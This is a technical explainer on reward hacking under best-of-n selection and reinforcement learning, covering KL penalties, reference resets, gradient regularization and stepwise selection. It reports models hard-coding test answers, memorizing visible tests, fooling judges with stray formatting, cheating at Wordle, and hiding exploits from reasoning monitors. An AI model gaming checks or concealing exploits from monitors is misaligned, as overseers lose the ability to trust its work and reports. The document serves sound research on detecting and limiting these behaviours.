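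The draws also have to be independent, and they aren't if an agent remembers its earlier attempts. In an experiment from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory carried over between games, and could cheat by accessing the hidden solution. They often needed several games to discover the exploit, but after using it once they almost always used it again. An estimate of p from isolated attempts would badly underestimate the exploit rate late in such a run.

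### Exploits that tie with honest solutions

A test suite can give the same perfect score to a correct program and one that only looks correct. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) documents the second kind in real software-engineering tasks, including patches that branch on sample inputs, expected strings or the names of test fixtures. A program with an accidental bug that the tests miss has the same effect on selection, so it counts as an exploit here too.

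With a pass/fail proxy, best-of-n picks at random among the outputs that pass. Let a be the probability that a base-model output is correct and passes, and b the probability that it is an exploit and passes. Iyengar derives an exact formula for the success rate, and the exploit rate has the same form:

exploit rate = b/(a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^n].

The bracket is the probability that at least one draw passes. The fraction in front is the share of exploits among passing outputs, which doesn't depend on n. In the following table, exploits make up 1% of base-model outputs on every task, and only the share of honest solutions changes.

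| Honest solutions in the base model | Exploit share among passing outputs | Best-of-10: correct | Best-of-10: exploit | Best-of-100: correct | Best-of-100: exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8% | 86% | 4.3% | 95% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 17% | 38% | 7.7% | 83% | 17% |
| 1% | 50% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 43% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 6.1% | 61% |

The danger is therefore greatest on hard tasks, even if the base model exploits the tests no more often on them. On the hardest task in the table, going from ten draws to 100 raises the share of correct answers by 5 percentage points and the share of exploits by 51. With only ten draws, most of those additional exploits would have been failing programs, and the engineer would at least have known that the task was unsolved.

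An agent that retries until the tests pass has no fixed n. It returns exploits at the full rate b/(a + b), however many attempts it needs. If the task is impossible, a is zero and every program it submits is an exploit. Some benchmark tasks are close to impossible. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software issues, and Iyengar counted 26 that none of 175 submitted systems had resolved.

A KL penalty also leaves the ratio of exploits to honest solutions unchanged. If passing scores 1 and failing scores 0, the tilted distribution with beta = 0.2 returns exploits 4.6% of the time on the easiest task in the table and 57% of the time on the hardest. Exploits were equally common on both tasks before tilting.

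*Countdown-Code* (2026) defines the exploit share more strictly, as the fraction of cheating solutions among those that pass the visible tests. A monitor reads the visible tests, the hidden tests and the code, and flags solutions that copy values from the tests or return hard-coded results. Failing the hidden tests doesn't by itself count as cheating, since the cause may be an ordinary bug. This stricter count is right for studying whether a model cheats, but an engineer choosing n should also count bugs that the visible tests miss, because selection favors them just as strongly.

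### How the exploit share changes with the model and the checker

A stronger base model makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to catch. Iyengar used the original tests of HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks, as the proxy and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were correct. Across 17 models, wrong programs from the better models passed the original tests more often. The rate was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o.

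Either effect can be larger. If the weak model solves 10% of tasks and the strong one 90%, then with those pass rates for wrong programs, exploits make up 12% of the weak model's passing programs and 3.3% of the strong model's. But if the strong model gets harder tasks and solves just 10% of them, and its wrong programs still pass 31% of the time, 74% of its passing programs are exploits. People tend to give better models harder work, so an exploit share measured on last year's model and tasks may be far too low for this year's. Iyengar likewise concludes that developers should measure a checker's error rates again whenever they change the model.

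With reward models, part of this problem comes from a badly placed threshold for accepting answers. Iyengar compared wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar adjusted the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine did, which is about what chance would give. This adjustment isn't possible with a fixed test suite, because it has no threshold.

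Asking several judges doesn't always lower the exploit share either, since they can all accept the same convincing wrong answer. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with the majority of nine calls raised the acceptance rate, in relative terms, by 5.2% for wrong answers and only 2.6% for correct ones, so the overall exploit share rose slightly. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%.

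### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

Under the pass/fail formula, the success rate on a task never falls as n grows and levels off at a/(a + b). A turning point appears only if an exploit does more harm than an unsolved task.

Suppose a correct program earns 1, an exploit costs c and an unsolved task counts as 0. The expected value on one task is

(a − c × b)/(a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^n].

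Every extra draw helps if honest solutions are more than c times as common as exploits and hurts if they are less common than that, in which case the engineer should not attempt the task at all. A single task therefore has no turning point where extra draws switch from helping to hurting, but a mixture of tasks can have one. Suppose c = 4, honest solutions make up 50% of outputs on the easy half of the tasks and 0.1% on the hard half, and exploits make up 1% on both.

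| n | Average value per task |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.35 |
| 26 | 0.01 |
| 50 | −0.30 |

The first few draws solve nearly all the easy tasks. After that, almost everything that newly passes is an exploit on a hard task.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern on HumanEval. They generated 200 programs per task, accepted the first one to pass the original tests, and checked it against the larger test set. They gave a correct program a benefit of 1 and tried several penalties for a wrong one. At a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though they ignored the cost of computing. At high enough penalties, it was zero.

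The share of wrong programs among the accepted ones rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt is independent of the last. This happened because HumanEval tasks are mostly either very easy or very hard for a given model, so the tasks with no accepted program after a few attempts are the hard ones. The rise was steep for Llama-3.1-70B and gradual for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

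Few of these exploits looked like cheating. In a sample of ten accepted but wrong programs from HumanEval and a similar benchmark, the recurring problems were faulty logic, unhandled edge cases and slow code. One program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to integers. It passed because the original tests contained only integers. An engineer who screens for hard-coded answers would miss this kind of exploit.

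Stroebl and colleagues also compared models at unlimited n. Weaker models had a higher share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests, which limited the accuracy they could reach by drawing more samples and using the same tests. For several of them, this limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt.

### A bound on the loss from best-of-n

Huang and colleagues put the benefit and the risk of drawing more samples into one bound. Choose a comparison policy, for example one that always returns a random correct answer. Once n is large enough, and up to a constant factor, the expected true reward of best-of-n is lower than that policy's by at most

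R × C × ln(R/ε)/n + √(n × ε²).

R is the largest possible reward, and ε² is the proxy's mean squared error on base-model outputs. C, the *coverage coefficient*, is the ratio of the comparison policy's probability for an output to the base model's, averaged over the comparison policy's outputs. If 20% of base-model outputs are correct, a policy that returns only correct answers makes each of them five times as likely, so C = 5. If 0.1% are correct, C = 1,000.

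The first term is the loss from drawing too few outputs to find a good one, and it shrinks as n grows. The second is the loss from relying on the proxy, the same √n × ε limit as before. If we ignore the logarithm and hold R fixed, the sum is smallest when n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), and the loss is then proportional to (C × ε²)^(1/3).

By these exponents, if a better reward model cuts ε to a tenth, the best n for the bound rises about 4.6-fold and the guaranteed loss falls by the same factor. If correct answers become eight times rarer, the best n rises fourfold, but the guaranteed loss doubles. Harder tasks need more samples, and with more samples the proxy's errors are more likely to determine the outcome.

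Huang and colleagues also prove a better bound that uses the comparison policy's largest probability ratio instead of its average. The first term then shrinks as exp(−n/C). For a policy that returns a random correct answer, the largest ratio and the average are equal, and exp(−n/C) is close to the probability that none of the n draws is correct. So on tasks where every answer is either right or wrong, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to the best that any method can guarantee.

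An engineer can't get a usable number from the bound because its constants are unspecified and C and ε vary from prompt to prompt. The bound also doesn't account for which answers the proxy scores wrongly, although underrating answers that wouldn't be selected anyway does no harm under best-of-n.

### Measured turning points

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) reported an early example in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, using GSM8K, their set of 8,500 grade-school math problems. They trained a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 as a verifier to judge solutions written by another model of the same size. Accuracy rose until each problem had 400 candidate solutions, then started to fall, and they attributed this to rare solutions that fooled the verifier. They used 100 candidates in most of their tests because this gave most of the benefit with modest computation.

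Two later papers ran ordinary best-of-n as a baseline for new selection rules. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested n from 1 to 512 with a small Llama model and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers per prompt with several small models and selected among up to 8,192 of them, using four reward models. Their percentages are relative to the base model's accuracy with one sample, so −12% means accuracy fell to 88% of its starting value.

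| Source | Base model | Proxy | Task | n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | GPT-3, 6B | Trained verifier, 6B | GSM8K | 400 | Peak, then decline |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | OpenAssistant | GSM8K | 512 | 79.3% at the peak, 71.5% at n = 512 |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | OpenAssistant | MATH-500 | 512 | 11.5% at the peak, 8.5% at n = 512 |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | OpenAssistant | BIG-Bench Hard | 512 | 17.3% at the peak, 1.7% at n = 512 |
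| Huang and colleagues | Phi-3-Mini | OpenAssistant, 1.4B | GSM8K | 8,192 | −5.6% against one sample |
| Huang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | OpenAssistant, 1.4B | GSM8K | 8,192 | −12% against one sample |
| Huang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | OpenAssistant, 1.4B | MATH | 8,192 | −20% against one sample |
| Huang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | ARMO-RM, 8B | GSM8K | 8,192 | +64% against one sample |
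| Stroebl and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and Code Llama | Original tests | HumanEval | 5 or fewer | Peak in net value at a cost of 4 |

Accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%, a drop too large for random scoring errors to explain. If the scores were pure noise, best-of-n would pick a random answer and accuracy would stay where it was at n = 1. Among the answers it scored highest, the reward model must have ranked wrong ones above right ones.

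Yu and colleagues give examples of this. For a question about how much laundry three people do, the reward model gave its highest score among 1,000 answers to a long, step-by-step solution based on a misreading of the problem, which arrived at 50 pounds instead of 100. For another question, it ranked a short, correct solution in the required format 976th out of 1,000. They conclude that the reward model scores length as if it were quality. They also note that many answers to easy problems contain the right number in the wrong format, which may account for part of the fall on GSM8K.

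All the base models in the table are small or old, and none of the numbers would carry over to a current model. More recent evidence comes from coding agents, which can run the tests, revise their program and run the tests again within a single attempt. In *SpecBench* (2026), every model could reach a full score on the visible tests for every task, and a hidden set of tests measured what the agents had built. The gap between the two scores grew with the complexity of the task. Some agents wrote features that worked individually but not together, and some memorized the visible tests in a lookup table. Although n is nominally 1, the agent has optimized against the tests many times, and the visible score can no longer separate good programs from bad ones.

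### Where more samples kept helping

If a checker never accepts a wrong answer, b is zero, so the exploit share is zero at every n. Stroebl and colleagues give proof checkers as the main example. A proof checker may reject a valid proof or run out of time, but another draw can still succeed. Exploits can still occur if someone has stated the theorem wrongly, because the checker also accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement.

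Weaker checkers can also be good enough over the range people use. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs for CodeContests, a set of programming-competition problems, and found that the public tests rarely accepted wrong ones. With a budget equal to four samples per task from an 8-billion-parameter model, the best allocation solved 3.2% of tasks. This rose to 16.5% with a budget of 256 such samples, with no sign of a ceiling. Iyengar also proves a version of the nk deduction for checkers. If a checker accepts one wrong answer in 10,000, it loses at most one percentage point at n = 100 compared with a checker that accepts none.

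ARMO-RM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, is the clearest case among learned proxies. When it chose the best of 8,192 samples, Mistral-7B's accuracy was 64% higher on GSM8K than with one sample, and about twice as high on MATH. Huang and colleagues also examined its scores for 20,000 answers from another small model, but for only one GSM8K problem. The highest-scoring answer was correct, so a large enough n would always select a correct answer, unless a wrong answer too rare to appear in that sample scores higher.

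### Why the numbers differ so widely

The choice of proxy can determine whether best-of-n sampling helps or hurts. For Mistral-7B on GSM8K at n = 8,192, replacing the OpenAssistant reward model with ARMO-RM turns a 12% loss into a 64% gain. At such a large n, the result depends almost entirely on which answers the proxy ranks highest.

The task matters almost as much. Yu and colleagues used the same base model and reward model throughout, but accuracy fell from its peak by a relative 10% on GSM8K, 26% on MATH-500 and 90% on BIG-Bench Hard. Correct answers were much rarer on the last two, so wrong answers had fewer correct ones to outscore. They add that the reward model is less reliable on problems much harder than those it was trained on.

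The base probability of exploits can easily differ by a factor of 10,000 between two setups. By the square-root rule, this alone would move the turning point by a factor of 100, close to the 80-fold difference between Stroebl and colleagues' five attempts and Cobbe and colleagues' 400.

Those two numbers also rest on different assumptions about how much harm a wrong answer does. Cobbe and colleagues counted a wrong answer as no worse than no answer. Stroebl and colleagues' limit of five applies when a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. If they had assumed that wrong programs do no harm, more attempts wouldn't have lowered their results, because with a pass/fail proxy the results would then level off without declining. An engineer who uses a published n also accepts its assumption about the harm of a wrong answer.

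## Setting and checking the KL penalty during training

A published beta is even harder to reuse than a published n. Beta sets the penalty, in units of reward, for each nat of KL divergence, so its effect depends on the scale of the reward, and training algorithms rescale rewards in different ways. They also differ in how they estimate the divergence and how they use the estimate. Two runs with beta = 0.05 can therefore have very different penalties, and in one of the setups below the penalty has no effect on average.

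### Fixed or adaptive beta

The simplest choice is a fixed beta, which engineers usually pick by trying several values. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 0.04 to 0.10 for a 2.8-billion-parameter one, both on a summarization task.

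Many recipes use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several outputs per prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In the version described in *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper on image generators, the KL penalty is not divided. The effective coefficient, in units of the original reward, is therefore beta times the standard deviation. If four of eight programs pass, the standard deviation is 0.5, so a beta of 0.05 gives an effective coefficient of 0.025. If a reward model's scores for eight similar answers have a standard deviation of 0.02, the same beta gives 0.001. The penalty is therefore weakest when the rewards in a group are closest together, which is when their differences are most likely to be noise. Ackermann and colleagues used a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out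 the division.

With an adaptive beta, a controller instead keeps the KL divergence near a target by raising beta when the measured KL is too high and lowering it when the KL is too low. This removes the dependence on the reward's scale. In the simplified coding example, exploits outscore honest programs by 0.4 and make up 36% of outputs at beta = 0.1. If the gap were 0.8, their share at the same beta would be 97%, but a controller holding the KL at 0.99 nats would double beta and keep the share at 36%.

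The drawback of an adaptive controller is that it lowers beta whenever KL is below the target. If real improvements need only 0.3 nats and the target is 1 nat, the policy uses the rest for anything else that raises the score. Setting a minimum for beta limits this problem. With a fixed beta, a newly discovered exploit can show up as a jump in KL, but an adaptive controller keeps KL flat by raising beta, so beta needs to be plotted too.

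### Estimating the divergence from samples

Nobody can sum over every possible text, so training software estimates the KL divergence from the tokens that the current model writes. Let r be a token's probability under the base model divided by its probability under the current model. There are three common estimators:

- K1 = −ln r
- K2 = (ln r)²/2
- K3 = r − 1 − ln r

Suppose the base model is equally likely to write token A or token B, while the current model writes A 90% of the time. The true divergence is 0.37 nats.

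| | Token A | Token B | Average over the current model's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| K2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| K3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

Unlike K2, K1 and K3 average to the true KL divergence. Developers often prefer K3 because it is usually less noisy and never negative, but it can spike. If the current model samples a token that has probability 0.001 under it and 0.5 under the base model, K3 adds 493 nats to the total, while K1 subtracts 6.2. An exploit that had a one-in-a-million chance under the base model adds at most about 14 nats with either estimator. A huge spike in a K3 curve is therefore more likely to come from a token that the model has nearly stopped using than from an exploit.

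### In the reward or in the loss

PPO for language models traditionally subtracts the KL estimate from the reward. Training then treats the estimate as a fixed number and makes outputs with a high estimate less likely. GRPO adds the estimate to the loss, where the software differentiates the estimate itself while holding the sampled tokens fixed. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) showed that an estimator with the right average can still push the weights in the wrong direction. They derived the gradients for K1 and K3 and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics.

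| Estimator and position | Gradient, on average | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

Using the K1 estimate of KL in the loss fails because the gradient of a log-probability, averaged over the model's own samples, is always zero, so the penalty only adds noise. Shah and colleagues tried betas of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and training was unstable at two of the four for Qwen and three of the four for Llama. An engineer could set beta to 1 and see a plausible KL curve in the logs even though the penalty isn't working.

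The two-token example suggests why K3 in the reward is worse. The current model writes token B too rarely. K1 gives B a bonus of 1.61, which pulls the model back towards the base model. K3 penalizes B by 2.39, far more than it penalizes A, which makes B even rarer.

K3 in the loss is GRPO's standard penalty. According to *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), its average gradient is that of the *forward KL*, which averages the log-ratio over the base model's outputs instead of the current model's. The forward KL mainly penalizes a model for abandoning what the base model used to write, and does much less to stop it from adopting something that the base model almost never wrote. Suppose a single token decides whether a program will be an exploit, with a base probability of 1% and a lead of 0.4 in reward. Ignoring GRPO's rescaling, the best policies under the two penalties are easy to compute:

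| Beta | Exploits under the intended penalty | Exploits under the forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.9% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 75% |
| 0.05 | 97% | 88% |

Under the forward KL, if the exploit's lead is larger than beta, its optimal share is at least about 1 − beta/lead, however rare it was in the base model. With beta = 0.2 and a lead of 0.4, this is 50%, even for an exploit with a base probability of one in a million, which the intended penalty would keep below one in 100,000. The tilted distribution's cap of exp((maximum − mean)/beta) on probability ratios doesn't apply here, though training still has to sample the exploit before it can reinforce it.

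K1 in the reward is therefore the best match for the theory. Shah and colleagues also found that it produced better models, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain. They checked answers against the correct solution, so their results concern stability and accuracy, not exploits. *EMA Policy Gradient* shows that K2 in the loss has the correct gradient for each individual token, but runs that use it should log the divergence with K1 or K3. Every option is biased when an older copy of the model wrote the outputs, as happens in asynchronous training. Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty can still stabilize such runs.

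### Which model to measure from

The penalty measures drift from a *reference model*, which is often the latest checkpoint before reinforcement learning. In some coding runs of *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), developers had already fine-tuned that checkpoint on synthetic documents and on instructions. The KL in such a run can be low even if the earlier stages changed the model a lot.

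A fixed reference gives the clearest guarantee, but it can slow learning. He et al. observe that as the policy improves, the penalty can dominate the loss, so updates shrink. They therefore apply the penalty only to the roughly 10% of samples that the proxy rates most highly compared with two other reward models, and they periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy.

The second change is a *reference reset*. Suppose each round of training reaches its exact optimum. The first round multiplies the base model's probabilities by exp(reward/beta) and rescales them. The second round starts from the result and multiplies by exp(reward/beta) again. After k rounds, the total factor is exp(k × reward/beta), which is what a single round with a coefficient of beta/k would give. In the simplified coding example with beta = 0.2:

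| Rounds | Equivalent beta without resets | Share of exploits | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the original base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 6.9% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 36% | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.067 | 80% | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 97% | 0.12 | 4.32 |

The KL from the latest reference never exceeds 0.42 nats, and it falls in the last round, when almost every program is an exploit. The sum over all four rounds is only 0.96 nats. The stated beta no longer limits the distance from the original model, so anyone who uses resets should keep the original model and also log the divergence from it.

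### The gradient-regularization study

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on summaries of Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter model as the gold reward model. They reset the reference model every 200 steps in most runs. The table gives win rates against reference summaries, as judged by the gold model.

| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
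| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets appear to do more than lower the effective beta, because no fixed beta tested worked as well. After 1,200 steps (six rounds), a Pythia 1B run at beta = 0.3 with resets and one at beta = 0.06 without them had similar proxy rewards, roughly as expected from the beta/k rule, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. Dividing beta by the round number while keeping the original reference worked better than a fixed beta, but not as well as resets.

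The beta/k rule describes where each round ends if training reaches the optimum, while Ackermann and colleagues' explanation covers how training gets there. Just after a reset, the reward climbs quickly and the gradients are large. If training continues after the reward has levelled off, the gradients shrink. Small random changes to the weights then lower the reward by less, and the proxy makes fewer errors on the policy's current outputs. The next round therefore starts where the proxy is more accurate, which also explains why longer rounds helped.

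They argue that exploits often sit on narrow peaks of the proxy reward. For example, adding stray formatting to a wrong answer may raise its score sharply without changing its quality. If similar outputs have similar true rewards, a large difference between their proxy rewards must be an error, and a policy on a broad, flat peak encounters fewer such errors. Their proof assumes continuous, normally distributed outputs, so it applies to text only by analogy. It also doesn't rule out a broad peak in the proxy reward where the true reward is low.

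The KL penalty may account for some of the gap. Ackermann and colleagues put it in the loss, using the standard estimate from the TRL software library. The beta/k rule assumes that training applies the intended KL penalty, but neither K1 nor K3 gives that penalty's gradient when used in the loss. Repeating the comparison with K1 in the reward would help to separate the two explanations.

The researchers then dropped the KL penalty and penalized the size of the gradient instead, a method they call *gradient regularization*. Each update computes a gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, computes a second gradient on the same outputs, and uses the difference between the two to steer towards smaller gradients. In one setup, the method raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is little compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating outputs.

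| Task and proxy | Qwen2.5 size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model (win rate) | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, rule-based check (accuracy) | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, language-model judge (accuracy) | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
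| | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The last row shows the clearest case of overoptimization. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 37.5% of the problems before training. Training it against a judge that could see the correct answers, without a KL penalty, reduced this to 1.9%. In a similar run, the smaller model learned to fool the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags.

The comparison somewhat favors gradient regularization. On GSM8K, the researchers didn't tune either penalty's strength, but they tried two learning rates for gradient regularization and didn't report doing the same for the KL penalty. On the instruction task, GPT-4.1 Nano both labeled the training comparisons and judged the final answers. The researchers repeated the 1.5B instruction experiment with three reward models, and with the most accurate one, resets did slightly better than gradient regularization.

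### Whether reasoning models keep the penalty

Recipes for reasoning models differ on whether to include a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues say that the 2025 reports on the open-weight models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 describe training without the penalty, while the Kimi K2 report describes keeping it. DAPO, a 2025 training recipe, also omits the penalty. Developers leave it out mainly to let the policy move further from the base model. Ackermann and colleagues add that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. Developers who keep it do so for stability.

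The GSM8K results suggest that whether the KL penalty helps depends on the proxy. With a rule-based check of the final answer, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight points and barely changed the larger model's. With a language-model judge, accuracy was 1.9% without the penalty and 55.5% with it. Test suites are also rule-based, but they can accept wrong programs, so the case for dropping the penalty doesn't automatically carry over to coding.

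When a reward has several parts, a model can take shortcuts even if the check is reliable. In the GSM8K setup, an answer could earn up to three points for its format but only two for being correct. Without regularization, the smaller model did better on format but worse on accuracy than with gradient regularization.

*Wrong the Same Way* measures how beta affects the share of exploits. In one setting, a strong penalty kept that share near the base model's level, while training without a penalty would have lowered it. The paper's experiments with a tiny multiplication model show why the share changes. All prompts use the same weights, so rejecting a wrong answer on one prompt makes it less likely on the others too. When each wrong answer passed on only one of the 64 prompts, exploits fell from about 13% of accepted answers to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer passed on every prompt, they averaged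 16%, with large differences between runs. In theory, a strong penalty would hold both near 13%. That would help against an exploit that works on every prompt, but it would also preserve one that training would otherwise have removed.

The learning rate mattered even more. When a wrong answer passed on every prompt, a learning rate of 0.001 raised the share of exploits by an average of 3 percentage points, and 0.003 raised it by 60, with almost the same proxy reward. By default, the researchers used the smallest learning rate whose final proxy reward was within 0.001 of the best. This is a sensible precaution for larger models too.

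### Exploits that laboratories report

Exploits are still a concern with current models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment of cheating and specification gaming, which means exploiting a flawed score. In early December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report claiming that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is encouraging, but a low rate in a finished model doesn't show how often exploits came up during its training.

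Monitors often look for exploits in a model's written reasoning, which works only if the exploits appear there. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's report for a small run, not part of any production model, in which training put direct pressure on the reasoning. Signs of exploits in the solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of exploits missing from the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% is a fair measure of the rise in total exploits, the number missing from the reasoning roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions stayed about constant. A drop in suspicious words is therefore reassuring only if signs of exploits in the solutions also fall.

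### Reading the logs and choosing when to stop

The clearest warning sign is a proxy reward that keeps rising while quality on held-out prompts falls. In Ackermann and colleagues' run with the smaller model and no penalty, the judge's score rose sharply, but test accuracy peaked early. Detecting such a peak takes a fairly large test set. A drop from 60% to 55% equals two standard errors when each checkpoint is tested on about 780 outputs. Something other than the proxy needs to grade those outputs.

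Average accuracy can hide a decline on hard problems. Ackermann and colleagues grouped MATH questions by how often the base model solved similar ones. Without regularization, accuracy fell from 39.0% at step 250 to 37.6% at step 1,000 on the second-hardest group, while it rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest. With gradient regularization, both groups improved.

An increase in output length is harder to interpret, because a reasoning model may need more steps for harder problems. One check is to compare outputs of similar length from early and late in training. If the held-out grader scores the late outputs higher overall but not in this comparison, the model may have learned mainly that the proxy gives long answers higher scores.

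A large jump in KL on a few prompts can go unnoticed in the mean, so the log should include the highest per-prompt values, and someone should read the outputs behind them. Total KL adds up over tokens, so comparisons between prompts should use outputs of similar length. It is also worth plotting the size of the gradient, which rose as exploitation began in the judge experiment, although it might not rise if the exploit sits on a broad peak.

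Pooling accepted outputs across all prompts can distort the measured share of exploits, because training changes how many accepted outputs each prompt contributes. In an example from *Wrong the Same Way*, the pooled share would rise by nearly six percentage points even though the share on each prompt stayed the same. Averaging the per-prompt shares avoids this.

None of these signals gives an exact stopping time, so it helps to save checkpoints regularly and choose among them afterwards. The highest held-out score out of twenty checkpoints is partly luck, so a fresh set of prompts gives a fairer estimate. If several checkpoints score within the margin of error of each other, the earliest is usually the best choice because it has generally moved least from the base model.

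## Long outputs, agents and imperfect base models

Best-of-n can multiply an output's probability by at most n if selection happens once, after the output is complete. Many systems select repeatedly along the way. A coding agent may propose four commands, run the one with the highest score and then propose four more, and a text generator can do the same every few words. Each selection can multiply probabilities by up to n again, so the total increase can exceed a factor of n.

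A *trajectory* is the full sequence of steps. The probability of a ten-step trajectory under the base model is the product of ten probabilities, one for each step given the steps before it. Using best-of-4 at every step can raise each of these probabilities at most fourfold, so it can raise the trajectory's probability by a factor of at most 4^10, or 1,048,576. Drawing four complete trajectories and keeping the best also generates 40 steps, but can raise a trajectory's probability at most fourfold.

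KL divergence grows much more slowly than the ratio cap. Beirami and colleagues prove that under stepwise selection it is at most the value of the formula for a single selection multiplied by the average number of selections. For best-of-4 at ten steps, this limit is 10 × 0.636 ≈ 6.4 nats. A single best-of-n selection reaches the same divergence when n is about 1,575, so inferring the ratio cap from the divergence would give a figure more than 600 times too low.

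How close an exploit gets to the cap depends on how many steps it takes. Overwriting a test file takes one step. If the base model has the same small chance of overwriting the file at every step, stepwise best-of-4 makes this at most about four times as likely over the whole trajectory. Another exploit might take three steps: finding the test file, copying out the expected answers and writing a lookup table. If each step has a 1% chance once the previous ones are done, the base model completes the exploit once in a million trajectories. Best-of-4 over whole trajectories raises this to at most four in a million. Stepwise selection that favors all three steps raises it to 61 in a million, close to the limit of 4^3, or 64.

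Stepwise selection needs a score for unfinished outputs. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses a *prefix scorer* to rate several short continuations of the text so far, and keeps the best. Ideally the scorer predicts the proxy reward of the finished output. If agents that find the test file tend to go on to get perfect test scores, an accurate scorer will rate finding it highly. A more accurate scorer can therefore bring a multi-step exploit closer to the cap.

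### What stepwise selection gains

Stepwise selection is popular because it gets much more reward from the same number of samples. Suppose each of ten steps is independently good half the time, and the reward is the share of good steps.

| | Best-of-4 over whole trajectories | Best-of-4 at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Steps generated | 40 | 40 |
| Scores computed | 4 | 40 |
| Good steps, on average | 6.6 of 10 | 9.4 of 10 |
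| Ratio cap | 4 | 1,048,576 |

Whole-trajectory selection needs about 490 trajectories, or 4,900 steps, to match the stepwise reward of 9.4. Its cap is then 490, about 2,000 times lower than the stepwise cap. So selecting whole trajectories is milder even at equal reward, but it takes over a hundred times as much computation.

The difference between choosing among whole sequences and choosing at every step grows quickly with length. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses this kind of reward, an average over m independent steps. Nearly all long sequences score close to the mean, so the number of whole sequences needed to raise the reward by ε grows like exp(2mε²). Going from 50% good steps to 70% takes about 3,000 sequences at 100 steps and 8.9 million at 200. Best-of-2 at every step reaches 75% at any length. The numbers are only illustrative because, according to the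 paper, steps in real text are not independent and real rewards almost certainly don't add up this neatly.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) found that picking among four candidates every 16 tokens gave a higher reward than best-of-16 over whole responses. The test used 1,024 dialogue prompts and responses of up to 256 tokens. Best-of-16 can make a response at most 16 times as likely as it was under the base model. Picking among four candidates every 16 tokens involves 16 selections in a full-length response, which raises that cap to 4^16, or about 4.3 billion.

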